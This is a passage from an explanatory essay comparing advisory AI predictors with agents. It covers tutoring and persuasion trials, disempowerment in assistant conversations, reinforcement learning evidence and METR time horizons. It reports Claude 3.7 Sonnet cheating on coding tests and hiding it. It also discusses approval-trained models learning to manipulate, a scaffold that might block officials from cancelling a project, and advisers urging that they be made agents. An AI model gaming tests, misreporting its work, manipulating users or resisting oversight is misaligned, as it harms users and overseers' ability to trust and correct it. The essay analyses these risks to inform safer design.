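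The guarded tutor avoided nearly all of this harm, but its students did no better in the exam than students with a textbook. The trial didn't isolate the effect of the hints, because the guarded tutor also had the solutions and the teachers' notes. Students with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

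Later trials suggest that the way people use an AI matters at least as much as the way its designers restrict it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave adults fraction problems, let some of them use a chatbot that already had the answers, and then took it away without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, people who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the final problems, while people who had never had it solved 77%. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

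In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that ordinary chatbots helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

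The tasks may explain why this result differs from the Turkish one. The undergraduates needed to understand new material, and most often asked the AI to explain concepts. The high-school students needed practice at maths, which they lost whenever the chatbot did the work for them.

A tutor can also withhold too much help. If it refuses to explain something, the student may just stay confused. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave some university students an AI tutor from the start and made others read alone first. The students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, where a standard deviation measures how widely scores vary.

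*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. It found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning gains within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. That margin is fairly wide, since the other effects here are about the same size or smaller. In a course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that earlier access to AI raised homework marks but made no significant difference to marks on the next exam, which students took without AI.

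### A tutor that plans for its student

Most of these tutors wait for a question. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues add a program that chooses what the student practises next. From the student's answers and chats, the program estimates how well the student started, how quickly they learn and how good they could become. It then simulates many sequences of problems and sets the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted performance. After the student tries it, the program updates its estimates and plans again.

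They tested this in a five-month programming course with 770 students from ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same guarded chatbot, and the half who also had the adaptive problem sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final exam without AI. The Hechinger Report notes that all the students had volunteered for the course, and that beginners gained more than students who already knew some Python. Because the trial had no group without a chatbot, it shows only the value of choosing problems well.

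This program is goal-directed in Bengio and colleagues' sense, since it prefers one future for the student over another. It is harmless mostly because its affordances are limited to choosing among four levels of difficulty. A tutor that pursued the same aim through unrestricted conversation could find other ways to raise a student's performance, such as frightening them about their future. Teachers would have far more to watch for, even though the aim would be no worse.

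### Drafting a statement that a group will accept

The best-known AI mediator is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built and tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars. Each writes a private opinion. A language model reads all five and drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each neighbour would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these rankings to choose a winner. The neighbours then criticise the winning statement. The language model uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the system chooses among them in the same way.

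The voting rule can change which draft wins. Say draft A would close the street, B would leave it open, and C would close it on school mornings only. Two neighbours rank the drafts A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. If the rule counts only first choices, C comes last with one vote. If it compares the drafts in pairs, the compromise, C, wins because it beats both A and B by three votes to two.

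More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Tessler and colleagues report that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were less divided after the mediation, whereas reading each other's opinions without mediation did not bring them closer.

According to The Living Library's summary of the study, the designers trained the machine to maximise the group's approval. This gives the mediator a modest aim, but approval is an imperfect measure of agreement. All five neighbours might approve of "our street should be safe and convenient for everyone", and the council would learn nothing from it. The participants' ratings for informativeness suggest that the machine's statements were usually more useful than this. It is harder to tell whether the participants' views moved together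 because they understood each other better or because a well-written draft persuaded them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that despite much speculation and many demonstrations, relatively few experiments have measured how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from Communications of the ACM, accepts the earlier study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in a debate. The neighbours will still share a street after the vote, and arguing in person might have helped them learn to trust each other, which they can't do by sending criticisms to a machine.

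### When advice becomes control

Suppose the closure goes to a local vote, and a resident asks an AI adviser about it. The adviser says the closure would probably prevent six injuries a year and add four minutes to some journeys, and shows the evidence for both figures. The resident decides to vote for it. The adviser influenced that decision, but by giving true reasons that the resident could check and reject.

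The adviser could instead mention the injuries and leave out the delays. Every sentence would still be true, but the adviser would have made part of the decision by choosing what the resident saw, and the resident would have no easy way to notice.

The resident could instead ask how to vote and follow the answer. Even if the advice were honest and complete, that would make little difference to someone who doesn't read the reasons. The resident would be acting on the recommendation automatically, like the script that loads traffic plans.

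Following advice is often sensible. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) distinguish deference from "situational disempowerment". People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By this definition, a driver who follows GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice may not have been disempowered either.

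That definition depends on how things turn out, so it can miss a risk. A resident who obeys an adviser that happens to be right counts as fully empowered until the adviser is wrong. A useful check is whether anyone would have caught the error if the advice had been bad. If the resident, a neighbour or a newspaper probably would have, the adviser was still advising, but if nobody would have, it was in control of the decision.

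### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

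Facts worked better than psychological techniques. An AI told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told simply to be persuasive. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than half a point.

The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind, and had the chatbot send the reply with the largest predicted effect. For open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and made about 2.2% more of their claims inaccurate. The combination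 of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of the claims made with it were inaccurate.

The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. This is only partly reassuring, because a completely honest adviser with a lot to say could also be very persuasive.

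In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited another AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them. A developer could therefore make an adviser less persuasive by making its replies shorter and slower, but users may not want such an adviser.

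The participants were also bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. An adviser's accuracy will therefore depend mainly on the people who train and supervise it, because its audience can't be relied on to catch its mistakes.

All of these results come from paid surveys, where people had a reason to keep talking. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. But the experiments measured conversations about a single issue, while someone who uses the same adviser every day could hear its arguments many times.

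### Handing over judgement

Experiments on persuasion can't show how often people give up their own judgement in ordinary life. Sharma and colleagues studied this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. So that researchers didn't have to read private messages, another Claude model rated each conversation for signs that the assistant might be distorting the user's view of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that depended on their values.

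Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting a user's view of reality, such as by confirming their belief in a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

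Many of these users asked the assistant to take over. Some had it write every message to a romantic partner, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. A few came back and said they regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%.

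These numbers are rough. The main ratings measure a risk of harm, and a conversation can be rated as risky even if the user ignores the advice. Actual harm is probably more common than the study could detect, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant, and people with a false belief don't know that it is false. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so this is an easy test to pass. The study also covers only one company's product.

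### What approval rewards

One reply to all these worries is that an adviser without aims has no reason to manipulate anyone. The models in the persuasion experiments had instructions to persuade, but a predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues propose would gain nothing from a resident's vote, so it would have no motive to hide the delays or flatter the resident.

This reply is convincing for a system that has such training, but most assistants learn from human ratings instead, and they may learn to manipulate people if that earns good ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief. Users seem to give worse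 ratings for harm they notice and better ratings for some of the harm they don't. The Turkish students similarly failed to notice that the plain chatbot had set them back.

The next step of the argument has weaker support. Developers usually train a separate preference model on ratings and other data, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones a standard preference model scored highest. This barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so the model neither favoured them, as users apparently did, nor selected against them. However, a full training run optimises much more strongly than picking the best of 32 replies, and could find patterns that never appear among 32 ordinary replies.

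Liu and colleagues want developers to build AI that serves people's long-term abilities instead of their immediate satisfaction. This can conflict with the aim of keeping advisers free of goals. A tutor rewarded for a student's result on an exam six months away has a stake in what the student does until then. Myopic training would remove that stake, but the tutor's reward would then depend on someone's immediate approval.

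A reasonable compromise is to let people use the long-term results but keep them out of training. A school could compare two tutors by their students' marks on exams taken without AI, and keep the better one. This still selects for influence over students, but the selection is far weaker when people choose between two designs than when training makes millions of small adjustments to a network. Where a system needs to plan for a person's future, as the Taipei program did, its designers can limit what it can do.

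### One adviser for millions of people

An adviser with no aims can still change what a country decides. Suppose ten million people vote in a referendum and 49.5% of them intend to vote yes. Four million consult the same adviser, which describes the benefits a little more vividly than the costs. If this moves 2% of its users from no to yes, yes gains 80,000 votes and wins with 50.3%.

If those four million people instead used a thousand unrelated advisers, each with an equally strong slant in a random direction, most of the slants would cancel out. The typical net change would be about 2,500 votes, far too few to affect the result. People have always had biased advisers, such as newspapers, priests and relatives, but there were many different ones.

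Neither the absence of aims nor honest training solves this problem. A careful company could measure and try to reduce its adviser's slant, but people disagree about what a balanced answer would be on many political questions. The company would also gain some power over the outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

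As with the critics of the vaccine plant, competition between suppliers would help only if their advisers made different mistakes.

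## Whether high ability requires training on goals

Most of these designs limit what the system learns in training. Bengio's Predictor never learns from the results of its published answers, and a system trained with MONA has no incentive to learn tricks whose value its overseer can't see. Developers might accept a small loss of ability for the sake of safety, but a large loss would leave advisers far behind agents on the hardest problems, which are the ones people most want solved.

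The pseudonymous essayist Gwern expects AI systems to be much less capable if they are not trained on goals. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be more intelligent and more profitable than tools, because the methods that teach a system to act also teach it to learn.

### Choosing as a kind of action

Running an AI system involves choosing which parts of a document to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. Training it involves choosing which examples the network sees and how much each one changes it, and someone also has to decide which experiment to run next. Gwern counts all of these choices as actions, and argues that a system that learns to make them well will get more out of the same data and computing power.

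Statisticians have long known that the choice of which data to collect matters. A medical trial can assign extra patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate, and Gwern cites gains of 50% or more over splitting the patients evenly. Fixed records also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the hospital records used to train a model may not show what follows a tenfold overdose. For some tasks, the records would contain almost no successes. For example, a robot arm that moves at random will hardly ever grip anything.

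Gwern's best example is AlphaGo. DeepMind's program first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from who won.

These examples are good evidence that choosing helps, but the choices carry very different risks. Language models, including base models, already use attention, which gives more weight to the relevant parts of a text. A network doesn't prefer one future to another just because it concentrates on the third sentence of a question. The same is true of a program that tunes a network's settings to reduce its error on a fixed dataset. A predictor can therefore have most of the items on Gwern's list. Experiments and self-play, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices, are the hard ones to replace.

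### Can an agent always imitate a tool?

Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except communicate. Where actions don't help, it does as well as the tool, and where they do help, it does better. If T is the set of systems that only answer questions, and A is the larger set of systems that may also act, then

best ability in A ≥ best ability in T.

This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. He also accepts that someone could agree with the proof and still believe the two sides are equal.

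A bigger limitation is that the proof compares the best possible systems, whereas developers get the systems that training produces. Searching a larger set of systems can easily produce a worse result. For example, the set of all computer programs contains the best possible forecaster, but nobody would look for it by trying programs at random. Gwern himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

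The proof also does not address trust. Suppose an agent and a predictor answer 1,000 test questions about drug safety equally well, but the agent's training rewarded it for a company's sales. The agent might answer every test question honestly but later understate a risk when its answer determines whether the company's main product stays on the market. A regulator who can't check the answers has good reason to prefer the predictor, even though the two systems have the same measured ability.

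Finally, a predictor and a scaffold together can also act, because the scaffold can run tests and give the predictor the results. The useful comparison is therefore between choices that a network has learned to make and choices that a programmer's rule makes for it, rather than between an agent and a predictor alone.

### Ten tests or two hundred

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the weakest dose of a new antibiotic that kills a certain bacterium. There are 1,024 possible doses, each equally likely to be the answer. Each test shows whether one dose works, and if a dose works, every stronger dose does too.

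If the laboratory always tests the middle of the remaining range, every result halves it. The range falls from 1,024 doses to 512, then 256, and after ten tests only one is left.

Now suppose it tests ten doses at random. The ten tested doses and the true answer are eleven random points, which cut the range into twelve gaps of equal average size. The results rule out everything except the gap on each side of the true answer. On average, these two gaps cover a sixth of the range, or about 170 doses.

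After n random tests, an average of 2/(n + 2) of the range remains. Narrowing the range to ten doses therefore takes about 200 random tests, while seven well-chosen tests narrow it to eight. The advantage of choosing tests grows with the precision the laboratory needs, so Gwern is right that a system that can't influence its data may need far more of it.

### A fixed rule can do the choosing

The laboratory doesn't need a system with aims to choose its tests, though. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes the standard measure of a good question, called expected information gain. This is the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it. In bits, 1,024 equally likely doses amount to an uncertainty of ten. If a test never errs and has a probability p of showing that the dose works, its expected gain is

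−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.47 bits when p is 10%. A scaffold could query the Predictor for p at every dose, then run the test with the highest gain. A programmer can write this rule in a few lines, and with perfect tests it always picks the middle of the range.

Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the program also has to subtract the uncertainty that comes from the test itself. Otherwise it could choose to toss a coin, because the result is as uncertain as possible, even though it gives no information about the antibiotic. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, even the best one gains only 0.53 bits, so the laboratory needs about 19 tests or more instead of ten.

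LawZero's reply to objections like Gwern's takes the same form. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the worry that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and adapt. They answer that people or readable scaffold code can act while the Predictor stays unchanged. The scaffold may search databases or run simulations if this improves the answer to the current question, and the results reach the Predictor only as information. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, its training should reward it for bringing answers closer to the Bayesian posterior, never for effects in the world. They leave designing a full agent of this kind to later work.

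Researchers have tried the basic arrangement in the game of 20 Questions, where a player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model proposes up to 15 questions about a hidden animal, and a program chooses among them by estimating the information gain of each. *BED-LLM* (2025) also applies the theory of experimental design to a language model's questions.

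The alternative is to train the model to ask good questions itself. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) does this by having one model question another for up to 20 turns. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains models on the questions of a Bayesian program, but finds no comparable benefit on tasks left out of the training. A written rule for choosing questions doesn't need to be relearned for new tasks, because its formula is the same in every field. However, it still needs good probabilities in each field, and it can choose only among questions that have been proposed.

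The simple rule also looks only one step ahead. A laboratory may need to spend a week calibrating an instrument, which reveals nothing about the antibiotic but improves every later test. The rule would never select calibration. The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly, because 15 possible tests with two results each give about 24 million branches after five steps. An agent can learn from experience which branches are worth considering. Gwern's argument is strongest here, since a short piece of code can't easily replace that kind of judgement.

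A scaffold also needs a safe subject to investigate. If it chooses whatever action most reduces its uncertainty about whether a bank will fail, it may start a run on the bank, for the same reason as the score-seeking oracle. The antibiotic is a safer subject because testing a dose doesn't change which doses work. If the tests could change the subject, people would have to approve the scaffold's actions or the designers would have to restrict them.

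### How much ability comes from prediction

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made the opposing case in 2023. He agreed that agents would be useful and that companies would build them. But he thought intelligence came mainly from the amount of computing power used in training, and that it would be very hard to find a better use of that power than prediction on fixed data. A network can't learn from trillions of examples if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

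Barak compared a pretrained language model to a forklift. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power used to train a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 went into pretraining the model to predict text, and a little further training made it a useful assistant. An agent that trades shares using GPT-4 would therefore get most of its intelligence from a model that had only learned to predict text.

A little training at the end can add a lot of ability, so its share of computing power is a poor measure of its contribution. The estimate is also out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis of data from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, forecast that reinforcement learning would make up a sizable fraction of computing costs in 2026 or 2027. Good text may also run out, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could overcome this by training models on data from the models' own interactions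 with simulations and the real world. A predictor could learn from records of such interactions too, but its developers couldn't reward it for the outcomes.

Bengio and colleagues argue that relabelling human writing as claims removes no information, so their Predictor, if accurate, could still do what a language model does. For example, someone could give it the opening of a news report and ask for the probability that the next word is "bank". Asking this about every possible next word would recover a language model's predictions.

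They say this holds in principle and that they have not tested it. Generating text this way might also be slow, because a Predictor that judges one statement at a time would need thousands of queries for each word, while a language model scores its whole vocabulary in one pass. More importantly, the claim compares the Predictor with language models trained to predict text. The strongest models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the claim is reassuring only if that training adds little that a predictor couldn't supply.

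### What reinforcement learning adds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. The training rewarded a model when its final answer to a maths problem was correct or its program passed a set of tests. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the problems covered maths, coding and visual reasoning.

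The measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a trained model always solves five of ten problems and never solves the rest, while the original model has a 5% chance of solving each of eight problems and no chance on the other two. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 50% of the problems on average and the original solves 4%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original almost certainly solves all eight, while the trained model still solves five.

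Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and passed them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

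The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest school-level maths problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning, at least as developers then practised it, made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but didn't add new kinds of reasoning.

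Training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve. Learning from written solutions is a form of prediction, so an advisory AI built as a predictor could gain ability from solutions that agents had found. But somebody would have to train those agents first, which defeats much of the purpose if the agents are dangerous.

### Getting more from a base model

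A model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts is of little use unless somebody can recognise the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get good answers on the first attempt without training the model or checking its answers. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power, which makes likely answers much more likely relative to the others.

Unlike choosing the most likely word at each step, this method favours openings that lead to a complete answer with a high probability. Suppose a model starts its answer with "First" 30% of the time and always continues in the same way. The other 70% of the time it starts with "Maybe" and then splits evenly between ten continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 7%. If the program raises the probabilities of the first word to the fourth power before sampling, it picks "Maybe"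 97% of the time, but if it does this to the probabilities of complete answers, it picks the one beginning with "First" 97% of the time.

No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program starts with a draft, rewrites parts of it, and keeps or rejects each change according to the model's probabilities. They reported results about as good as those from reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. If this worked generally, a scaffold could get the benefit of reinforcement learning from a model never trained with it.

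A later test was less encouraging. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba. It used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the harder AIME, an American contest for high-school students. These are the percentages of correct answers on a single attempt.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Karan and Du's method | After reinforcement learning |
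|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Even the 13.8% on AIME 2025 is about the same as the 13.3% that the model gets by always choosing its most likely next word. The long answers also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues set the same limit on answer length for all the methods, so a more efficient version might do better. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, concentrates the rewriting where the model is most uncertain.

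Zhang and colleagues also found that most of the difference between the models came from a small share of word choices. They let the base model write an answer but substituted the trained model's top-ranked word wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

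This result fits Barak's picture fairly well, since the base model did nearly all the writing. But Zhang and colleagues needed the trained model to make the important choices. Using the base model's own top choices of words at the same places recovered much less, and so did fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait". A scaffold that could make those choices without reinforcement learning would be a big step towards a capable predictor, but these experiments didn't produce one.

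Other researchers dispute the conclusion that reinforcement learning adds nothing new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can give a model abilities its base model lacks. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that new abilities might come from longer training and from tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns. Leading developers have since moved in that direction, so results from small models on short problems may be weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

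On long tasks, the distinction between adding an ability and making an existing one more reliable also matters little. Suppose a project has 200 steps, and the base model is able to do each one but gets it right only 90% of the time. It would complete the project about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the project 13% of the time, which is often enough to be useful.

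The result changes if a scaffold can check each step, because it can reject a wrong step and ask again. The base model then finishes the project after about 222 attempts at individual steps. So how much ability a developer loses by avoiding reinforcement learning depends heavily on how easily a program or a person can recognise a good step.

### Do long tasks require wanting something?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that success on long tasks goes together with wanting. In the vaccine project, a supplier might go bankrupt, the regulator might change a rule or a pump might fail, and no plan could anticipate every problem. A system that still gets the plant open on time must keep adjusting its actions to reach that outcome. Soares calls this wanting in a behaviourist sense, regardless of what the system feels. He thinks it would be close to a contradiction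 for a system to succeed at such tasks without more of this wanting.

Critics replied that the persistence could come from a scaffold that repeatedly tells a model to plan, criticise and carry out its work. One critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers judged at least as good as a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he thought it 85% likely that a model about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another participant objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", a fair criticism of both sides. Another reply was that a calculator remains a tool even when it is part of a machine that pursues a goal.

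Soares is right about the system as a whole, though almost by definition. Anything, including a health ministry, that reliably opens the plant despite obstacles wants to open it in this sense. It doesn't follow that the network has to contain the aim. As in the loop that ran the traffic lights, the aim could be in the scaffold, where the officials could read and change it.

But an aim that people can read can still be harmful. If the scaffold uses a predictor to rank every possible action by the chance of an on-time opening, preventing the officials from cancelling the project may rank highly. The prediction would be accurate, and the scaffold would act on it. The designers would therefore need to limit the scaffold's actions, as with any other agent. They would have the advantage of knowing what the system is trying to do, and of using a predictor that has no reason to hide the consequences.

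In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky also expect that AI will become more driven as developers train it to be more effective, and that longer tasks will require more initiative. They cite Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on coding tests and, according to users, hid the cheating. This is further evidence that rewarding results can encourage reward hacking, but it doesn't show that every route to high ability makes a system more driven.

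### What the evidence on long tasks shows

METR measures models' progress on long tasks by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task much faster than a person would. In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

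AI can complete much longer tasks than it could in early 2025, and its developers have used reinforcement learning extensively to achieve this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers. This supports Gwern and Soares more than Barak, because companies would not have needed reinforcement learning if training on prediction were enough.

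The timing is less clear evidence. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt noted that developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning without very large jumps. Developers were also training larger models and writing better scaffolds, so we can't tell from the growth in horizons how much each change contributed.

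Models do less well when success is hard to check. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Reinforcement learning has therefore helped most on tasks where a scaffold could also check a predictor's work, and has given agents a smaller lead over predictors on tasks that require judgement.

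### What a predictor and a scaffold could do

Forecasting is the easiest ability to train without goals. Past events provide plenty of examples, and developers can test a forecaster on outcomes they kept out of its training data. The forecaster can learn from past events without acting, although it may need new data about unfamiliar situations. An accurate predictor could plausibly match an agent at forecasting, particularly if a scaffold searches for recent evidence.

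Mathematical proof also looks promising, because a proof checker can verify a single step or a complete proof regardless of its source. A scaffold could generate many proof sketches, use the Predictor to estimate which are likely to work, and pursue those. It could also add finished proofs to the dataset for the next Predictor, much as AlphaGo learned from finished games. But the recent AI achievements that Genewein and colleagues list, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, come from systems whose developers did not follow LawZero's restrictions. A predictor might need far more computing power to reach the same proofs, or might not reach them at all.

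The information-gain rule works well for choosing experiments once somebody has listed the possible explanations and tests. Thinking of a new explanation or a clever test is harder. Current agents are also weak at this kind of work, if METR's evaluation-design task is a fair guide, so a predictor may be at less of a disadvantage here than in coding. Slow experiments reduce that disadvantage further. If each drug trial takes two years, a few minutes of human approval between trials adds almost no delay.

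Long projects are the most doubtful case. A scaffold can check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether an early design decision will cause trouble a week later. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make such decisions by using the results of earlier projects, but LawZero excludes this kind of training. The Predictor could study records of other people's projects instead, but nobody has shown that this works as well.

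A direct test would compare a leading model's base version with its fully trained version on METR's long tasks, using equally good scaffolds for both. Outside researchers can't easily run this test because the leading companies rarely release the base versions of their best models.

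## How advisers are turned into agents, and what users gain

Even if a predictor answered every question as well as the best agents, its users would still have to act on the answers themselves, and many would rather not. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of Google Maps users, who would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions.

An adviser can turn into an agent when a user writes a script that carries out its advice, when it recommends giving the AI more power, or when the developer retrains it on results. Different people control each of these, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

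### A script that asks what to do next

Suppose the owner of an online bookshop asks a chatbot every morning which books to reorder, then places the orders by hand. To save time, she writes a script that sends the model her aim (keep popular books in stock without wasting money), a list of permitted commands, such as checking stock or placing an order, and a log of everything done so far. The model replies with one command. The script runs it, adds the result to the log, and asks what to do next. It stops when the model replies that the job is finished or when the day's budget runs out.

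The loop that ran the traffic lights worked the same way. If the script waits for the owner's approval before each command, she can refuse any command she dislikes, but once she deletes the line of code that makes it wait, she is running an agent.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers this choice as a setting. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about one of the company's usage studies, reports that new users let Claude take every step without approval about 20% of the time, while users with at least 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Watching works well for code because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but it would work less well for the bookshop, where a supplier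 may already have shipped 500 copies of the wrong book.

### A plan that puts the AI in charge

Stuart Armstrong, who co-designed the counterfactual oracle, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an AI adviser may recommend that it be made an agent. Suppose the bookshop's owner asks for the best way to raise profits with the staff, money and equipment she already has. A good plan uses every resource well, including the AI, the shop's most unusual resource, which can watch every competitor's prices and react at any hour.

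The AI might predict that profits will rise by 4% if the owner changes prices weekly on its advice, and by 9% if it changes them every hour without asking. If both predictions are accurate, an honest ranking puts the second plan first. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter. This may not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the software into another system, or arranging matters so that people consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends.

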